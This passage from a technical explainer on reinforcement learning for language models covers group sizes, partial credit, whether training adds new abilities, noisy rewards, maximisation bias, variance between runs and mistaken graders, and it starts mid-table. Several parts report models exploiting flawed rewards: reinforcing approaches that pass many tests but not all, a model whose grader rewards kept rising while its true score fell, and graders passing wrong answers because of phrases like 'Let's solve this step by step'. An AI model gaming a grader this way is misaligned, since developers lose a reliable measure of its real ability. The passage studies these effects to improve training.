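| Hardest tasks removed | −6.0 |
| Loss averaged per attempt, so long attempts count for less per token | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for passing some of the tests | −1.8 |

The settings that keep the policy varied mattered about as much as the number of attempts. Without the drift penalty, the randomness of the model's choices collapsed after about step 70 and it stopped improving. Making two updates per batch led to a similar collapse, but it also doubled the number of updates and made each one noisier. Every row compares single training runs, and the runs with smaller groups also made fewer attempts in total.

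Stabilising the server that ran the simulated apps had a larger effect than anything in the table. Similar runs levelled off near 47% before the team did this and reached 73% to 74% afterwards. With a pass-or-fail reward, a server crash looks exactly like a failure by the agent. The approach also took a lot of compute, about 2,690 GPU-hours.

Applying the same principles raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, from 31.3% to 47.9%. However, the reward here was −0.2 for an attempt that produced no usable patch and 0 for a wrong patch. This let the model learn from groups of attempts with no successes, so it was a small step back towards reward shaping.

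### Partial credit and rewards for single steps

Partial credit is an alternative to large groups. If the reward is the share of tests passed, failed attempts can still receive different scores. Pu and colleagues object that this can reinforce approaches that pass many tests but could never pass them all.

GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts pass five tests out of ten and one passes six. The attempt that passes six gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only complete success among the eight, even though passing one extra test may mean little.

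In terms of the shaping theorem, partial credit at the end of an attempt works like a potential that isn't zero when the attempt ends. The agent keeps the reward for getting close, so a policy that reliably gets close can score higher than one that sometimes finishes.

But the AppWorld result is weak evidence that partial credit does harm. The score was 1.8 points lower with partial credit in a single run, a result Pu and colleagues call suggestive. The small difference is better evidence that their agent, which solved more than 20% of comparable tasks before training, didn't need partial credit. On the word-sorting task described earlier, the model started learning with partial credit after failing to with an exact-match reward. A developer who can't run enough attempts to see a success may have no better option.

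Rewarding individual steps is also meant to help with credit assignment, but it requires a way to identify which steps matter. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, found none that worked well for mathematics. Signals such as the model's uncertainty at each token, or patterns in its internal activity, ranked a key step above an ordinary one only 51% to 66% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A method that updated only the tokens where the solution could branch scored 59.0% on 500 competition problems, compared with 64.1% for plain GRPO. The models were small and the problems short, so the result may not carry over to agents that work for hours.

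### Whether training finds new solutions

Reinforcement learning may teach a model new solutions, or it may only make solutions the model could already produce more likely, which researchers call sharpening. They usually test for sharpening by comparing pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model that has learned new solutions should stay ahead of its base model even when both get many attempts.

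Reinforcement learning often does not teach a model to solve problems that its base model couldn't already solve with enough attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on mathematics by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64, so the base model solved more problems when both had 64 attempts. That experiment cost only about three dollars, but others have seen the same pattern. Standard benchmarks also contain few questions that could reveal a new ability. *MATH-Beyond*, by Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, reports that existing base models already solve nearly every question on two popular mathematics tests if they get 1,024 attempts at each question.

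Fan measured which mistakes GRPO removes by sorting the errors of a 1.5-billion-parameter model according to what would have corrected them.

| What would correct the error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Less random sampling | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| A majority vote over 16 attempts | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Someone who could recognise the right answer among the 16 | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| Nothing, because none of the 16 was right | 16.4% | 16.4% |

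All of the improvement came from the first two rows, where the model already favoured the right answer. Results got slightly worse where it favoured a wrong one.

Suppose the answer is A for 70% of problems and B for the rest, and a model cannot tell the two types apart. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it is right with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If it always answers A, it is right with probability 0.7. Maximising the reward therefore trains the model to stop answering B. If it later became able to tell the two types apart, it would have no correct attempts at the B problems to learn from.

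Fan proposes subtracting from each attempt's reward the share of the other attempts in its group that gave the same answer. A common wrong answer then scores below a rare wrong one, so the model can learn even from a group in which every attempt fails. In one simulation, this raised pass@16 from 86.6% to 97.8%. Fan tested the method in simulated environments, not on language models, and acknowledges that it cannot reach answers the model never gives.

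Pu and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that training added abilities that repeated sampling from the base model cannot reach. Their trained model completed 86.9% of AppWorld's normal tasks in one attempt each, while the base model completed 58.9% with the best of four attempts. Four attempts are too few to support this conclusion, because a base model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 19% chance of solving it within four attempts and a 96% chance within 64.

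Skills that combine or transfer provide better evidence of new abilities. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that language models can acquire new skills in reinforcement learning by composing ones they already have. In one run of the key-and-hammer game, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching tools under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain that training had reinforced a general habit of switching tools after repeated failure, which the model had practised on the other rules.

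Both effects can occur in the same run. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) found that an image model mostly got better at drawing what it already could, but also began to succeed on prompts that its base model had never got right. Of these prompts, it improved fastest on those that combined objects from its training prompts.

Without help getting started, whether a model learns a task depends largely on how often the base model already succeeds at it. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned all 10 physical mechanisms for which more than 10% of its initial answers were correct, but only 6 of the 32 for which fewer than 0.5% were correct.

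A model may fail to learn a problem even when some of its attempts are correct. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. The smallest of their three models improved with training on 26% of these problems and never produced a correct attempt on 24%. On another 30%, it produced some correct attempts but its success rate stayed below 10%.

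Chen and colleagues tried several ways to help the model learn from this last group. They replayed old successes so that every group of eight attempts contained exactly one, raised the group size to 64, weakened the limits on each update, and added similar problems and easier sub-problems. None of this closed the gap. Another language model graded the reasoning behind the correct answers and rated much of it poor. In one example, the model treated a solid region as a flat square and made several further mistakes but still arrived at the right volume, 32, so reinforcing that attempt teaches it nothing that works on another problem.

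This may explain why counting successes predicted learning so well in the key-and-hammer game but fails here. In the game, an attempt at a changed lock can win only by using the right tool, so every win is a good example of the skill. But an attempt at a mathematics problem can also earn the reward with a lucky answer. Developers who choose group sizes based on the success rate should therefore read some of the successful attempts first.

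The experiments covered models of up to 3 billion parameters, and stronger models may reason soundly on the same problems. Chen and colleagues see more promise in further pretraining before reinforcement learning. In models given 20 billion tokens of this pretraining, the updates from hard problems were closer in direction to those from other problems, so training on one problem should help more with others. They did not test whether these models then learned the problems that earlier models had failed to learn in training.

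## Rewards that vary by chance

A reward can be noisy even when nobody has made a grading mistake. A customer may ignore a good advertisement because the phone rings, and a model that marks essays may give the same essay 6 on one reading and 8 on the next. If these errors average to zero, the expected reward of every action still equals its true value, so the noise does not change the best policy, but the agent needs more data to find it.

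The average of $n$ independent rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$ typically differs from the true average by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $\sigma$ is 1, the error is about 0.1 after 100 rewards and 0.01 after 10,000, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many rewards.

If every step adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the return over $T$ steps has variance $T\sigma^2$. An agent that compares two opening moves by their returns therefore needs ten times as many attempts when 100 noisy steps follow as when 10 do. Discounting caps the variance at $\sigma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about $5\sigma^2$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $50\sigma^2$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, so an agent that looks further ahead needs more data.

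### Telling two click rates apart

Suppose visitors click on one advertisement 0.5% of the time and on another 0.6% of the time. How many visits does it take to find out which is better? *What Broke & Why* gives the standard formula for the sample needed on each side of a comparison:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one observation. The value $z_\alpha = 1.96$ limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and $z_\beta = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A click with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the two variances add up to about 0.0109, which replaces $2\sigma^2$. For a difference of 0.001, the formula gives about 86,000 visits per advertisement.

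At that size the advertisements would earn about 430 and 516 clicks. The difference has a standard deviation of about 31 clicks, so the expected gap of 86 is just large enough to distinguish from chance. After only 1,000 visits each, the worse advertisement would have more clicks about one time in three.

Sparse rewards make this worse. Telling a rate of 5% from one of 6% takes only about 8,200 visits per advertisement, far fewer than telling 0.5% from 0.6%, although the relative improvement is the same. Telling 0.5% from 0.55% takes about 328,000 visits, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed.

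### Advertising for two banks

Sutton and Barto's textbook includes a case where clicks were both sparse and highly random. In *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh used records from two banks' websites, which showed each visitor one of several offers. The reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

| | First bank | Second bank |
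|---|---|---|
| Offers | 7 | 12 |
| Recorded interactions | about 200,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Interactions with randomly chosen offers | about 20,000 | 250,000 |

They trained two policies for each bank. The greedy policy predicted how likely a visitor was to click on each offer immediately, and usually showed the one with the highest probability. The long-term policy used fitted Q iteration, a version of Q-learning that trains on a fixed set of records, to maximise a visitor's clicks over repeated visits. Both policies showed some other offer 10% of the time.

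The team scored the policies by clicks per visit and by clicks per visitor, which can rank policies differently. If four visitors come once each and two of them click, the site gets 0.5 clicks per visit and 0.5 per visitor. If the four make 17 visits between them and click six times, it gets 0.35 clicks per visit but 1.5 per visitor. A car maker might achieve the second pattern by advertising its finance and servicing first and offering the discount later.

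At both banks, the greedy policy did best on clicks per visit and the long-term policy did best on clicks per visitor. These were the measures they were trained to maximise, so the result shows that the choice of return matters, but it doesn't show which policy would earn a bank more money. Only about 5% of visits were repeat visits, so the long-term policy had little to learn from.

Theocharous and colleagues could not try untested policies on real customers, so they estimated the results from the randomly chosen offers. They used importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. With seven offers, random choice shows the new policy's favourite one time in seven, while the new policy shows it 90% of the time, so a visit where the favourite was shown gets a weight of $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$. The weights multiply over a visitor's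 history. Someone who saw the favourite on all three of their visits would have a weight of about 250, but random choice would produce that history for only one in 343 visitors with three visits. A few people can therefore dominate the estimate, and the paper notes that estimation gets harder as histories get longer. Theocharous and colleagues reduced the variance by leaving offers made after a click out of that click's weight.

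They also reported the performance that each policy would exceed with a given confidence, so that a company could reject a policy whose high average might be due to luck. According to Sutton and Barto, Adobe announced in 2016 that the long-term algorithm would become a standard part of its marketing software.

### Maximisation bias

Noise that averages to zero does not distort the goal as long as the algorithm only adds and averages rewards. But Q-learning also takes the maximum of several estimates, and when these are noisy, that maximum is too high on average.

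Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the agent estimates the value of each from one sample with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten samples is about 1.54 on average, so the agent values the state at about 1.5 when it is worth 0, an error called maximisation bias. With 100 samples per action, the bias shrinks to about 0.15, but by then the agent may have pursued worthless states for a long time.

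Sutton and Barto demonstrate this with a choice between two moves. Going right ends the attempt with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Going left is always a mistake, but some of those actions look good by luck, so Q-learning at first went left far more often than right. Even at the end of training, it went left about 5 percentage points more often than its exploration required.

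The bias arises because the same samples both choose the best action and measure its value. Double learning keeps two tables of estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and trains them on different experience. One table chooses the action and the other values it:

$$Q_1(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q_1(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\,Q_2(S_{t+1}, \arg\max_a Q_1(S_{t+1}, a)) - Q_1(S_t, A_t)\,]$$

On each step, a coin toss decides which table to update and therefore which role each table plays. In the example with ten actions, $Q_1$ might pick the seventh because its sample was 1.5. The sample for that action in $Q_2$ is independent of the one in $Q_1$, so its average is 0, the true value. In Sutton and Barto's test, double Q-learning showed almost no bias.

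Double learning needs twice the memory but no more computation per step. Each table learns from half the experience, so its estimates are noisier. The method can also underestimate the best action's value when actions differ in value, because $Q_1$ sometimes selects an inferior action, which $Q_2$ then values correctly.

### How GRPO can turn chance into overconfidence

Although GRPO takes no maximum, it can also change the goal because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a random yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so an honest forecast would earn the highest reward on average.

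For example, suppose the true probability of "yes" is 80%, and a group contains two forecasts, 80% and 99%. The 99% forecast scores 0.21 higher when the answer is yes but 3.00 lower when it is no, so on average the 80% forecast scores 0.43 higher. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring forecast an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between them. The 99% forecast scores higher four times out of five, so its average advantage is +0.6, and training reinforces it.

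In a simulation, GRPO drove the forecasts to the lowest or highest probability available. When the team used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter language model on the results of real gene experiments, the model's stated probabilities were off by 29 percentage points on average, compared with 4 or less for PPO and for GRPO without the division. All three methods produced models that were almost equally accurate at guessing the more likely outcome, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. These results are a good reason to leave the division out when outcomes are random and the model's confidence matters.

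### One human reply out of several

Randomness can also come from the way a developer builds the reward. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, studied models that learn to recommend films from Reddit threads. A request in their main data set drew 5.3 replies on average, and 88% of the suggested titles each came from only one person. The leading method, Rank-GRPO, picks one reply for each training example and rewards the model's list only for the titles in that reply. A good list can therefore score well or badly depending on which reply the method picked.

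In a 2-billion-parameter model at the start of reinforcement learning, the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. On similar data, the figure was 66% for books and 79% for music.

Averaging over the replies removes this noise without changing the expected reward. Suppose one of five people named a film. When the algorithm picks a single reply, a list that contains the film earns 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. Scored against the average of all five replies, the list earns 0.2 every time. Li and colleagues' method, ReMaRk, differs slightly in that it gives the full reward for any title that anyone named and samples each request equally often instead of once per reply.

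With seven base models and three data sets, ReMaRk needed 25% to 53% of the training steps to match the recall that Rank-GRPO reached after 2,000 steps. Recall is the share of people's suggestions that appear in the model's list. After 2,000 steps, ReMaRk's recall was 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points higher. With much longer training the gap mostly closed, and at two of the three model sizes compared in most detail it was too small to distinguish from chance. This is roughly what one would expect if noise slowed learning without changing the goal.

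Reducing noise explains only part of ReMaRk's benefit, because ReMaRk also made the reward less sparse. When Rank-GRPO scored lists against a single reply, all eight lists in a group got the same score 55% of the time, so the model learned nothing from those groups. Scoring against all the replies cut this to 12%. ReMaRk also changed the goal slightly, since a title that one person named counts as much as one that everybody named. When Li and colleagues used the average instead, the smallest model did about equally well, which suggests that the benefit came from pooling the replies rather than from how they were combined.

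Doubling the number of lists per request did not help Rank-GRPO. Every list in a group is scored against the same reply, so adding lists does not make the choice of reply any less random. A developer therefore needs to know where the noise comes from before adding more data.

### Baselines, batches and repeated grades

A baseline is usually the easiest remedy, since it reduces the variance of an update without changing its average. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect on mathematics and maze tasks and found it largest when there were few attempts per prompt. A baseline mainly removes differences between easy and hard tasks, and does not show whether a particular click was due to chance.

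Larger batches average out more of the noise, but it matters how the developer fills them. With $P$ prompts and $m$ attempts at each, the variance of an update is

$$\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{P} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{Pm}$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ comes from differences between prompts and $V_{\text{within}}$ from differences between attempts at the same prompt. A budget of 512 attempts could cover 512 prompts once or 64 prompts eight times. The second term is the same either way, but the first is eight times as large with 64 prompts. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) confirmed in experiments that more prompts gave a lower variance when the quality of the baseline was equal. GRPO cannot go all the way to one attempt per prompt, because its baseline comes from comparing attempts.

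Larger groups can still help. *REAL* (2026) trained a model to grade answers, and increasing the group size from 4 to 16 attempts per prompt raised the correlation between the model's grades and the reference grades from 0.637 to 0.679. But for a fixed number of prompts, larger groups mean more attempts in total.

If a grader's scores for the same attempt vary, the developer can grade each attempt several times and use the average. Suppose attempts vary in quality with a variance of 1 and each grade adds noise with a variance of 1. The reward for one attempt then has a variance of 2 if it is graded once and 1.25 if it is graded four times. Averaging the rewards of four attempts, each graded once, would reduce the variance to 0.5. Repeated grading therefore makes most sense when an attempt takes much more time or compute than a grade, as when an agent works for hours on one task.

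Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, combined repeated scoring with criteria written for each task, which raised a model judge's accuracy by 13.5 points, to 85.8%, on a benchmark of answers of known quality. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) instead left a model judge out of the reward, because the standard deviation of the judge's repeated results exceeded 20% of their average.

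Averaging different judges is less reliable than averaging one judge's repeated grades. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that training on a plain average of several model judges' grades worked no better than training on the best single judge's grades. They got better results than with any single judge when they gave confident judges more weight and dropped attempts on which the judges strongly disagreed. A plain average dilutes the best judge's grades with those of weaker judges, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the grades share.

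### Differences between training runs

Chance also affects whole training runs. Two runs with the same settings can end with different scores because they start from different random weights or sample different attempts. Researchers usually call these repeats "seeds", after the number that starts the random generator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues re-examined results on Atari games in 2021 and found that several widely cited improvements vanished or reversed once they allowed for this variation.

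The formula for clicks applies here too, with training runs in place of visits. In *What Broke & Why*, scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points. To detect a true gain of 5 points, a developer would need 16 runs of each method. A gain of 3 points would take 44 runs and a gain of 2 points would take 99. Few teams can afford to train a language model that many times.

The spread between runs can be much smaller. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained programming models three times per setting and found standard deviations of about half a point or less at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion. With a standard deviation of 1 point, about four runs of each method would be enough to detect a 2-point gain. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) measured a spread of about 1.6 to 2 points between runs, well below the 5.4-point gain it reports on a software benchmark.

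The AppWorld experiments tried each changed setting only once, so these figures help in interpreting their results. A 2-point spread between runs could easily explain the 1.8-point drop with partial credit, but is unlikely to explain the 17.4-point drop with two updates per batch.

Three runs may not be enough to show even the direction of an effect. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the effect of one reward was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs, and the differences between runs were larger than the difference between the two rewards being tested. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence intervals in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe robot control, narrowed quickly up to five runs and only slowly after that, so they settled on ten.

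Some of the variation comes from the test rather than training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested the same models 20 times on small mathematics benchmarks, and their scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. One of the benchmarks has only 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds more than 3 points.

Choosing the best of several noisy scores introduces maximisation bias. *What Broke & Why* describes a saved version of a search agent that scored 66.7% on about 36 questions and 55.6% on 500. At 36 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the version with the highest score has probably also been lucky. As in double learning, a developer can avoid this bias by choosing a version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

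In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) separated these sources of noise in a small grid game by training agents with and without memory 30 times each, then testing every trained agent three more times. About ten pairs of runs would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success. Many researchers instead report whether each run "acquired" the task by passing a threshold. Comparing agents that way would take about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variation in that measure came from luck in the test episodes. Two runs with the same true success rate can fall on opposite sides of the threshold by chance and be reported as opposite results.

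However, more runs cannot correct an unfair comparison. The agent with memory was ahead by 25 points, far too many to be luck, but it could also count the steps of an episode, which matters in a game with a time limit. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the current time step to an agent of the same size without memory, that agent came within 3.3 points of the one with memory.

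## Graders that make mistakes

A grader can reject a right answer (a false negative) or pass a wrong one (a false positive). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grading program that marks 12/36 as wrong because the answer key has 1/3. Faulty code can pass every test if the tests cover too few cases. A language model used as a grader may pass a wrong solution because it sounds convincing. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step" can be enough.

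These mistakes do not average out to zero as the chance variation in clicks does. When the reward is 1 or 0, a wrong answer can only get too much and a right answer too little. What matters for learning is how far apart the two remain, which Youden's index measures:

$$J = \text{share of right answers passed} - \text{share of wrong answers passed}$$

A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1. A grader that tosses a coin has a $J$ of 0, and so does one that passes everything. If $J$ is negative, the grader passes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

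El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both error rates for three publicly available reward models, after turning their scores into a pass or a fail.

| Reward model | Task | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

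### How J drives learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a grader that makes mistakes affects a model trained with GRPO. The model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. The grader passes a fraction TPR of right answers and a fraction FPR of wrong ones. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, right answers earn TPR on average and wrong answers earn FPR. The difference is $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, and the average reward over all attempts is $q = \text{FPR} + Jp$.

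GRPO subtracts the average reward from every reward and divides the result by the standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The subtraction doesn't change the gap $J$ between the average rewards of right and wrong answers, so the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong answer by $J/\sigma$.

Now suppose a single preference score controls how often the model is right. A right answer changes the score by its advantage times $1-p$, and a wrong answer changes it by its advantage times $-p$. Right answers occur with probability $p$ and wrong ones with probability $1-p$, so the average change is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the two advantages. A small change in the score in turn moves the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the result is

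$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1. If $J$ is positive, the model is right more and more often, and $p$ approaches 1. If $J$ is negative, $p$ falls towards 0. If $J$ is zero, $p$ drifts only by chance. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as $J$ is above zero, a grader's mistakes change the speed of learning but not its outcome. They estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

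They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python tasks and flipping correct verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation tasks. Each row in the table shows the average of five runs.

| $J$ | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
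| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The experiment supports the prediction about the sign of $J$. Training with a grader only slightly worse than a coin toss removed nearly all of the model's ability, although Rad and colleagues suspect that answers cut off at the length limit, which automatically scored zero, contributed to the loss.

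Rad and colleagues stopped training after two passes through the data, when the models with noisy graders were still behind, so their results provide much less evidence about the final outcome. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction directly (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training against automatic checks). In models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computation. However, the extra computation went into more attempts per prompt, which makes each update less noisy but doesn't replace additional updates.

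The prediction also fails if training penalises drift from the starting model, because noise weakens the reward signal relative to the penalty, so the model ends up closer to where it started. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the final accuracy in this case. In the simplest version, which omits the division by $\sigma$, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{J/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If a model starts at 20% accuracy and $\beta = 0.5$, it reaches 65% with a perfect grader ($J = 1$) and 40% with a grader that has $J = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it ends above 97% with either grader, so the effect matters mainly when the penalty is strong.

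Grader errors that affect only the speed of learning can still slow it a lot. With a perfect grader, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks as $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time, but if the grader rejects some right answers, the share shrinks as $1/t$. Reducing it tenfold late in training then takes ten times as much training instead of about three times.

The two rows with $J = 0.3$ show that the type of error matters too. Rad and colleagues call false positives especially dangerous, but under their formula this depends on how often the model succeeds. At a success rate of 12.8%, $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives, so learning is more than twice as fast with false negatives. At a success rate of 50%, both types slow learning equally, and above 50%, false negatives slow it more.

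### When right answers are rare

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and the grader passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The grader's $J$ is high, at 0.9. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right, and 95 of those earn a reward. Of the 9,900 wrong attempts, 495 also earn one. Wrong answers therefore receive 495 of the 590 rewards, or 84%.

The next table shows results for the same grader at other success rates. The last column compares the average speed of learning with the speed under a perfect grader, using the formula for $dp/dt$.

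| Success rate | Rewards that go to wrong answers | Speed relative to a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 32% | 78% |
| 1% | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 13% |

Learning still moves in the right direction on average, because the grader also rejects 9,405 wrong answers. A right answer has an average advantage of about +3.8 and a wrong one about −0.04. But these are averages over an unlimited number of attempts. With groups of eight, the grader rewards a right answer in only about 7% of groups, and rewards only wrong answers in another 31%. So about four in five of the groups that change the model reinforce only wrong answers.

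Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a useful mutation dies out in a small population by chance. If the model stops producing right answers altogether, even a perfect grader can't bring them back.

$J$ therefore leaves out how rare success is and how many attempts the developer can run. For hard tasks, comparing the false-positive rate with the success rate is more useful. When the two rates are about equal, roughly half of all rewards go to wrong answers.

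### Flipping verdicts at random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied both the number of grader mistakes and how they are arranged. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, with attempts sampled in groups of 16. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty of −0.25 for answers without a code block.

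The experiment corrupted the test results in four ways, with new errors drawn each time the model was given a problem. The table gives the final scores when the chance of a flip was 10%, measured with correct tests on 90 other problems.

| What each random decision flips | Final score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 |
| One test, for every attempt in the group | 0.881 |
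| All tests for one attempt | 0.863 |
| One test for one attempt | 0.852 |

Flipping every grade in a group does little harm. It exactly reverses the group's advantages, so if it happens to 20% of groups, four groups push the model the right way for every one that pushes it the wrong way, and 60% of the signal remains on average. Flipping individual grades within a group changes which attempts look better than others, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the distortion. The last three rows are based on two runs each, so their order is uncertain.

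Plesner and colleagues tried higher error rates mainly for whole-group flips, with three to six runs per setting. The average of two late evaluations stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training at error rates up to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. The confidence intervals are wide, ranging from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 at the 20% error rate. The best score fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%.

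These figures only weakly support the paper's title. The 20% tolerance applies to the mildest of the four arrangements, and an ordinary grader is unlikely to invert 16 verdicts at once.

The same paper also reports a more realistic experiment, in which a language model predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the trained model reached a best score of 0.871, against 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, although the rewards from the grader kept rising. Both graders passed more than 90% of correct programs, but a smaller share of the programs passed by the 4B grader were correct. There was only one run per grader, and the graders differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of error lowered the score. Still, the loss of about 20 points with the 4B grader is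 far larger than the loss from random flips at a 30% rate.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

One experiment seemed to show that the grader hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a series of increasingly useless rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition questions.

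| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin toss has a $J$ of zero, so Rad and colleagues' formula predicts no systematic improvement. Shao and colleagues trace most of the gain to a habit the model already had. In 65% of its answers it worked through the problem in Python code, which it could not run, and those answers were right much more often than the rest. Training on coin-toss rewards raised the share of answers containing code to over 95%. Making the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

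GRPO's clipping can cause random rewards to strengthen a habit. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but clipping holds back the rare token more, so common behaviour becomes more common. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer produced the steady gain, and accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

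The effect depends on the model. Useless rewards improved most of the Llama and OLMo models tested little or not at all, and made some worse. Forcing those models to write Python also lowered their accuracy.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to contaminated training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds that useless rewards can switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME 2025 competition fit this explanation. Its questions are newer than the models' training data, and rewards other than the one for right answers changed accuracy on them by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that useless rewards can help even without contamination, so recall may not be the full explanation.

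Shao and colleagues warn in their revised abstract that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvement in ability. They do not recommend training on random rewards, and they advise researchers to test new rewards on several model families.

### Wrong labels that were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used as labels. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and for others the checking program had marked an equivalent form of the answer as wrong.

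Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and compared the labels with these lists, first with a program and then with a language model. They removed the 16.4% of labels judged correct, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Trained on these, the same Qwen model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels. It scored 10.0 points lower on problems from the AIME competition and 8.5 lower on those from the AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

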